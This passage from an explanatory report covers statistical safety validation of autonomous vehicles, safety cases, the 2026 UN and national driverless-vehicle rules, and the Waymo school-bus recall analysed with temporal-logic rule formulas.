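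Before relying on an estimate, the tester should check that the proposal distribution can produce every known kind of failure, and search separately for other kinds.

### Faster estimates: two methods from 2023

Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, reduce the number of simulations by fitting a *surrogate*, a quick statistical model that predicts from the runs so far which other inputs will fail. In each round, the method picks three new inputs to simulate:

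- one where the surrogate is least certain
- one on the predicted boundary between passing and failing
- one drawn from the likely inputs that the surrogate expects to fail

After the last round, the surrogate classifies 250,000 points on a grid. The method adds up the likelihoods of the points the surrogate predicts will fail and divides by the total likelihood of all the points.

On three artificial problems with known answers, the estimates settled within 1,000 runs, and in two cases within about 100. Plain sampling and an adaptive form of importance sampling were less accurate even with up to 252,500 runs. With the same surrogate and about 1,000 runs, choosing inputs uniformly at random gave errors of 26%, 17% and 5%, while choosing them with the new method gave errors of 0.7%, 0.7% and 0.1%.

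The team then tested a neural network that finds runways in camera images for an autonomous cargo aircraft. They varied the angle of approach and the distance to the runway, and counted a missed runway as a failure. The method produced 571 failures in 999 runs, where plain sampling would have produced about 6. Its estimate of the failure probability, 0.0058, became stable after just over 400 runs. Plain sampling would need about 17,000 runs for a relative error of 10%, which suggests that the method needs roughly 40 times fewer runs, although the true probability for this system is unknown. The developers were using the results to supplement their application for certification by the US aviation regulator.

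The method fails when it stops exploring. In a test with 90 runs and two separate failure regions, the method using only the boundary rule tended to settle on one region, and its estimate was off by 94%. With all three rules, the error was 4%. The method is also better suited to systems with few inputs. The runway test had two, whereas a ten-second drive with several disturbances per timestep has hundreds. It is impossible to build a grid with that many dimensions, and the surrogate would need far more runs to locate the failures.

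Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, estimated crash rates for long drives in traffic. They trained the surrounding vehicles to decide when to make a dangerous manoeuvre, and used importance sampling to correct the resulting crash rate. Ordinary reinforcement learning works poorly here because almost every moment of a drive is uneventful and gives the program nothing to learn from. The team removed those moments from the training data and joined up the critical ones, which is what "dense" refers to. They report evaluations 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than with ordinary traffic, including tests of a real car on a track with simulated vehicles around it. At those rates, a test that would have taken 100 million runs needs between 1,000 and 100,000.

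Such a speed-up depends on the car under test. Attackers trained against one version of the software may miss a fault that appears in the next, and the estimate will then be too low for the same reason as in the toy junction example.

The diffusion-based samplers from the previous section generate varied failures, but they don't readily provide q(x) for each generated drive, which the tester needs to estimate the failure rate.

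### When the traffic model is wrong

All these simulation methods estimate the failure probability under p(x), so errors in the traffic model cause errors in the estimate. Moss and colleagues emphasise that their estimate depends heavily on the model of how aircraft approach a runway, and recommend learning that model from flight data.

Errors in the assumed probabilities multiply when a failure requires several rare events. If hard acceleration is three times as common as the left-turn model assumes, two hard accelerations in a row are nine times as common. Assuming that timesteps are independent may cause a larger error. Each step lasts 0.18 seconds, so a driver who has just accelerated hard will probably still be doing so in the next one. If hard acceleration continues into the next step half of the time, the pair occurs once in 2,000 encounters instead of once in a million. A confidence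 interval doesn't account for these errors, because it reflects only the limited number of runs.

With importance sampling, the tester can check how much the estimated failure rate depends on the traffic model by reusing the same simulated drives and results, replacing p(x) in the weights with another model and recalculating. If three plausible models give failure rates of 1, 4 and 500 in a million, the tester should report that range. The check works only if the proposal includes enough of the drives that are likely under the other models, and it cannot correct errors in the simulator's physics or sensors.

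### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* does without a traffic model. It uses a set of recorded drives to calculate a robustness value that the next drive will probably reach. The procedure is:

1. Collect n calibration traces and calculate the robustness of each.
2. Choose an acceptable error rate δ.
3. Sort the robustness values from lowest to highest, and take the one in position δ(n + 1), rounded down.

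The next drive's robustness will be at least this value with probability at least 1 − δ.

Suppose nine drives have these robustness values on the 10-metre gap rule, in metres:

0.6, 1.1, 1.4, 1.9, 2.3, 2.8, 3.0, 3.7, 4.5

With δ = 20%, the position is 0.2 × 10 = 2, and the value there is 1.1. The next drive will keep a gap of at least 11.1 metres with probability at least 80%. This calculation doesn't require a formula for the distribution. If the tenth drive comes from the same source as the other nine, it is equally likely to hold any rank from worst to best among the ten. It falls below 1.1 only if it ranks worst or second worst, a 2 in 10 chance. The "+ 1" in the procedure accounts for the new drive.

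*Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea during a drive. A program predicts the final robustness, and the calibration drives show how much such predictions tend to overshoot. If the prediction is 3.0 metres and the overshoot is at most 1.8 metres in the required share of cases, the monitor can guarantee at least 1.2 metres at that confidence.

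The 80% is an average over all the sets of nine drives that the tester might have collected. The true probability is below 80% for 44% of these sets and below 60% for 7%. The zero-failure bound is stricter about this variation between sets. If 19 drives all satisfy a rule, conformal prediction gives a 95% chance that the next one will too, while the zero-failure bound shows only that the violation rate is below about 15%, with 95% confidence.

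Conformal prediction doesn't reduce the amount of data needed to rule out rare failures either. The position in step 3 must be at least 1, so a guarantee that covers all but one drive in a million needs at least 999,999 calibration traces.

The ranking argument requires *exchangeability*, meaning that every ordering of the calibration drives and the new drive is equally likely. Nine dry afternoons and a rainy night are not exchangeable, and neither are drives from before and after a software update. Drives selected by a falsification search cannot stand in for ordinary traffic. If the distribution of drives changes only slightly, the guarantee weakens in proportion. For example, if no set of drives changes in probability by more than 10 percentage points, the 80% guarantee drops to 70%. But someone has to justify the 10-point limit, and for a new city or software release there may be no data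 yet to support it.

The guarantee can fail when traces depend on one another, even if nothing has changed. If an engineer cuts one long motorway trip into nine pieces, all nine share weather, traffic and road. Their robustness values will probably be similar, and the second lowest is little help in predicting tomorrow's trip. To predict whole trips, the engineer should take one trace from each of nine separate trips, chosen in the same way as the trip to be predicted.

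## Using the results in a safety case

A low violation rate is weak evidence of safety if the rule is wrong, the traffic model is unrealistic, or the real sensors miss things that the simulator reports perfectly. Before deploying a vehicle, engineers therefore combine the rate with other evidence in a *safety case*. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a safety case as a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that a driving system is free from unreasonable risk. The engineers make a claim about the vehicle, split it into sub-claims that would together establish it, and give evidence for each.

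### A safety case for one behaviour

Suppose the claim is "On dry motorways, at up to 30 m/s, this car will almost never hit the vehicle ahead in its lane." In the example below, the rule and the proof are real, but the test results are invented.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Could a non-specialist check it? |
|---|---|---|
| The rule requires a long enough gap. | The RSS distance formula and the proof by Strauss and Mitsch | Partly. Anyone can read the rule and its example (43 metres at 20 m/s), but the proof needs an expert. |
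| The rule's assumptions hold for this car and these roads. | 200 brake tests, all at 4 m/s² or more, and the hardest braking in recorded traffic | Yes, by comparing the measurements with the assumed values |
| The planner keeps the gap if it knows where other vehicles are. | A formal check of every plan before the car carries it out | No |
| The sensors measure the gap accurately. | Test drives with a second, more precise measuring system | Partly. The errors are easy to read, but it takes an expert to judge whether the tests were hard enough. |
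| Engineers have found and repaired the main kinds of failure. | Failure descriptions with their precision and coverage, and new tests after each repair | Partly. Anyone can read the descriptions and watch replays, but not judge how thorough the search was. |
| The remaining violations are rare. | 30,000 random simulated drives without a violation | Partly. The arithmetic gives an upper limit of 1 in 10,000, but the traffic model needs an expert. |
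| The operator will notice if any of this changes. | A monitor on every car, and a violation rate at which the operator withdraws the software | Yes, if the operator publishes the counts |

A strong result for one sub-claim can't make up for a weak one elsewhere. If a single brake test gives 3.5 m/s², less than the proof assumes, the proof is still correct but no longer applies to this car. The planner check relies on the gap reported by the sensors, so it can approve a dangerous plan if they overestimate that gap. Even for an easy check like braking, 200 good tests only show, at 95% confidence, that no more than 1.5% of stops are weaker than assumed, while the proof requires that none are.

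Non-specialists may also overestimate how much they have checked, so engineers could include the borderline drives from the review procedure in the safety case.

### The UN rules

In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). One, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, is for countries that signed a 1998 agreement, including the United States and China, and each country decides how much of it to put into national law. The other, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals. Under a notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, it will take effect around 30 January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object.

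An automated driving system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver and must comply with traffic rules, according to the law firm Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation*. Sidley's account of the January draft covers the evidence that manufacturers must provide:

- a safety case, including the conditions in which the system is meant to operate
- results from simulation, test tracks and real roads, with reasons to trust the simulator
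- a safety management system, which auditors check periodically
- monitoring after release, with reports to the authorities about safety-relevant events
- a recorder in the vehicle for safety-related data

The draft's requirements for driving behaviour are short and readable. One is that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". A computer can't evaluate this until someone defines "cause", which RSS attempts to do. Sidley notes that the draft sets no quantitative performance requirements. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, a co-chair of the drafting group said the rules rely more on safety management, safety cases and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

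This flexibility lets one regulation cover many kinds of vehicle, but it means the manufacturer proposes the thresholds and the authority judges them. Some of the assessment is also unfinished. In September 2026, the UK listed requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no matching assessment provision, according to GlobalAutoRegs' summaries of working papers.

Another of these papers supports using simple, readable measurements. The European Commission examined 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes to see which measurements could warn of danger. Following distance separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, and time to collision scored 0.832. A score of 0.883 means that, given a random crash and a random stretch of normal driving, following distance will rank the crash as more dangerous about 88% of the time. Following distance may score well partly because two vehicles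 are always close together just before they collide.

Japan has raised the harder problem of how to assess systems in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decisions. A monitor can still check the gaps such a car keeps, but engineers can't easily test its planning and perception separately, the way they do in the example safety case.

### National rules and machine-readable law

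In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and Sidley reports that no federal regulation specifically covers automated driving systems. US law requires federal vehicle safety standards to be specific and objective, which would suit formulas well, but NHTSA has not yet written such a standard for automated driving. In July 2026, it asked for comments on new voluntary guidance that may include chapters on safety cases and on obeying the laws of several jurisdictions.

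The EU already approves automated vehicles under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*. Manufacturers must document that the system is free of unreasonable risk in the relevant traffic scenarios, and the regulation sets parameters for those scenarios. Its tests check how the vehicle responds to national traffic rules. ETSC, a European road-safety group, objected to draft rules that it feared would let manufacturers show compliance with another country's traffic law through an audit alone. It wanted road tests in each country where the vehicle would drive.

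In the UK, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses the standard of a careful and competent human driver. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission consulted on this standard and two alternatives. Some respondents considered all three too low, and some wanted a measurable standard. "Careful" is hard to measure for the reasons given earlier. Irvine (2023) notes that Britain's Highway Code is unstructured text for human readers, and proposes rewriting such rules in a structured form of English.

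China published a mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July 2026. It applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. China's representative at the UN had said the national rules would follow the UN draft but add more detailed provisions.

None of these authorities appears to require machine-readable traffic rules. The UN draft mandates no specific technology, so manufacturers can apparently choose whether to use formulas as evidence. Each company can then translate the same law with its own thresholds, and a car that passes one company's test might fail another's. A public set of formulas would prevent this. The closest official work is a prototype database by FHWA, the US highway agency, that links the text of traffic regulations to driving situations and jurisdictions. A shared database like this could save each company from interpreting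 the law separately, though someone would still have to choose the thresholds.

### What companies publish

Waymo's standard for releasing software is "absence of unreasonable risk". Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (2023), in *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, classify the company's criteria for driving behaviour along five dimensions:

- how severe the possible harm is
- whether the car starts a conflict or responds to one
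- which driving ability is involved
- whether the system is working normally
- whether the criterion applies to single events or to totals

An outsider can follow this scheme but can't run it on a trace, because it sorts criteria and doesn't state driving rules as formulas.

Mobileye has published its RSS rules as formulas, so outsiders can check recorded drives against them, prove theorems about them and dispute their assumptions. But RSS covers distances and right of way, and a car could satisfy it while illegally ignoring a stop signal.

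Readable rules seem to be central to Mobileye's published safety argument and a small part of Waymo's, which relies heavily on crash statistics. Waymo may well use precise rules internally. If so, publishing them would let others check whether they match the law.

### The school-bus recall

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a stopped school bus with flashing red lights and wait until the signal ends. In September 2025, an Atlanta television station showed a driverless Waymo car going around such a bus. According to NHTSA, which opened an investigation in October, the car passed close to children getting off, then drove past the bus's extended stop arm. The agency thought similar incidents had probably occurred before, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

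*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025) gives Waymo's explanation of the fault. Waymo's software is designed to avoid obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes drove on because the software determined that the car was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle.

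In the first known case, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph and then continued before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. On 30 October a company committee decided to issue a correction, which all affected vehicles received between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. It filed the recall on 10 December, covering 3,067 vehicles that had already received the correction.

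The violations continued, and the US accident investigator, the NTSB, is examining incidents in Austin, Texas, on 12 and 14 January 2026. It has not yet determined a cause. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the recall had fixed the problem. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished the update. The later incidents may have causes other than the one Waymo described.

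### The rule as a formula

Let "must stop" become true when a stopped school bus ahead has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, and the car still has room to stop 6 metres short of it. It stays true until the bus ends its signal. The 6 metres and the 30 seconds below are invented, and a real version would need the exceptions in each state's law. An engineer might first write:

□ (must stop begins → ◇[0,30] (speed ≤ 0.1 ∨ signal off))

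This formula means "when the car has to stop for a school bus, it comes to a standstill within 30 seconds, unless the bus ends its signal first". It misses the main danger in the recall because it doesn't require the car to stay stopped. A car that stops 12 metres short of the bus, waits two seconds and drives past while children are crossing would satisfy it. The car in the 22 September case would have violated the formula only because it never came to a complete standstill.

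A better rule is:

□ (must stop → gap ≥ 6)

Here the gap is the distance from the car's front bumper to the nearer end of the bus, and it becomes negative once the bumper passes that end. The car must stay at least 6 metres away while the signal lasts. In the example, the robustness is +6 while the car waits and −10 when its front bumper is 4 metres past the nearer end of the bus.

The software also had a competing aim of keeping out of the way of priority vehicles. Waymo says its correction ensures that this aim no longer takes priority over waiting for the bus. This suggests that waiting would now rank higher in a rulebook, though Waymo hasn't published a ranking. Similar conflicts could arise under the UN rules, which also forbid unreasonable disruption to traffic. The UK has proposed guidance to clarify that normal interactions, such as slowing for traffic lights, do not break that requirement,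 and the UN working group plans to consider priority vehicles in its next phase.

### Which steps could have caught it

Waymo has not published its test rules or scenarios, so the following is inference from its recall report.

A specification with the better formula could have flagged any drive of this kind in the tests. Reviewers might have spotted the weakness in the first formula by trying to construct a bad drive that obeys it. An online check using the better formula could have rejected the plan to drive on, as long as the car still recognised the bus's signal.

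Scenario coverage was probably the best chance to find the fault before release. Waymo says that the features for priority vehicles already existed and that the behaviour appeared only with the new prediction method. Engineers therefore needed to rerun school-bus scenarios on the August release, including some in which the car might seem to be blocking the bus. A test that ended as soon as the car stopped would have missed the fault, even though a coverage report would list "school bus with flashing lights" as tested. A search for such cases could vary the position of the bus, the length of the wait and the movements of other priority vehicles.

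Simulating random driving would have been a poor way to test for these violations. At two million miles a week, 12 citations in about seven weeks is roughly one per 1.2 million miles. The true violation rate would be higher if some violations went uncited, but most simulated miles would still have contained no school bus. Engineers should therefore sample encounters with stopped school buses and report violations per encounter.

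Testing perception alone would probably not have revealed the original fault. According to Waymo, the cars began to yield and then made a bad decision, so they had already recognised that they should yield. Perception could still have contributed to the later incidents, whose causes remain unknown.

Monitoring after release detected the problem, but slowly. Waymo took 38 days from the first known case to decide on a correction, and another 18 to update the last car. At its usual mileage, the fleet would have driven about 16 million miles in those 56 days. Because there were no collisions, crash counts would not have revealed the problem. A monitor that reported every violation of the better formula might have shortened the delay, especially if Waymo had decided in advance what level of violations would lead it to withdraw the new release.

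The correction needed its own evidence. Waymo says it validated the new software, but the recall report doesn't say how many encounters it tested. Engineers would need about 3,000 random encounters without a violation to show, by the zero-failure bound, that the fault now occurs in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters. They would also need to look for other reasons a car might drive past a bus, since a test built around the first fault could miss them.

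Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. That comparison helps show how much danger the fault added, but it can't settle whether the behaviour is acceptable. Koopman and Widen propose that a vehicle should meet several criteria at once, including lower overall risk than human drivers, no transfer of risk to vulnerable people, and no driving that would be negligent in a human. Under these criteria, a fleet with far fewer crashes than human drivers could still fail because of how it behaves around school buses.
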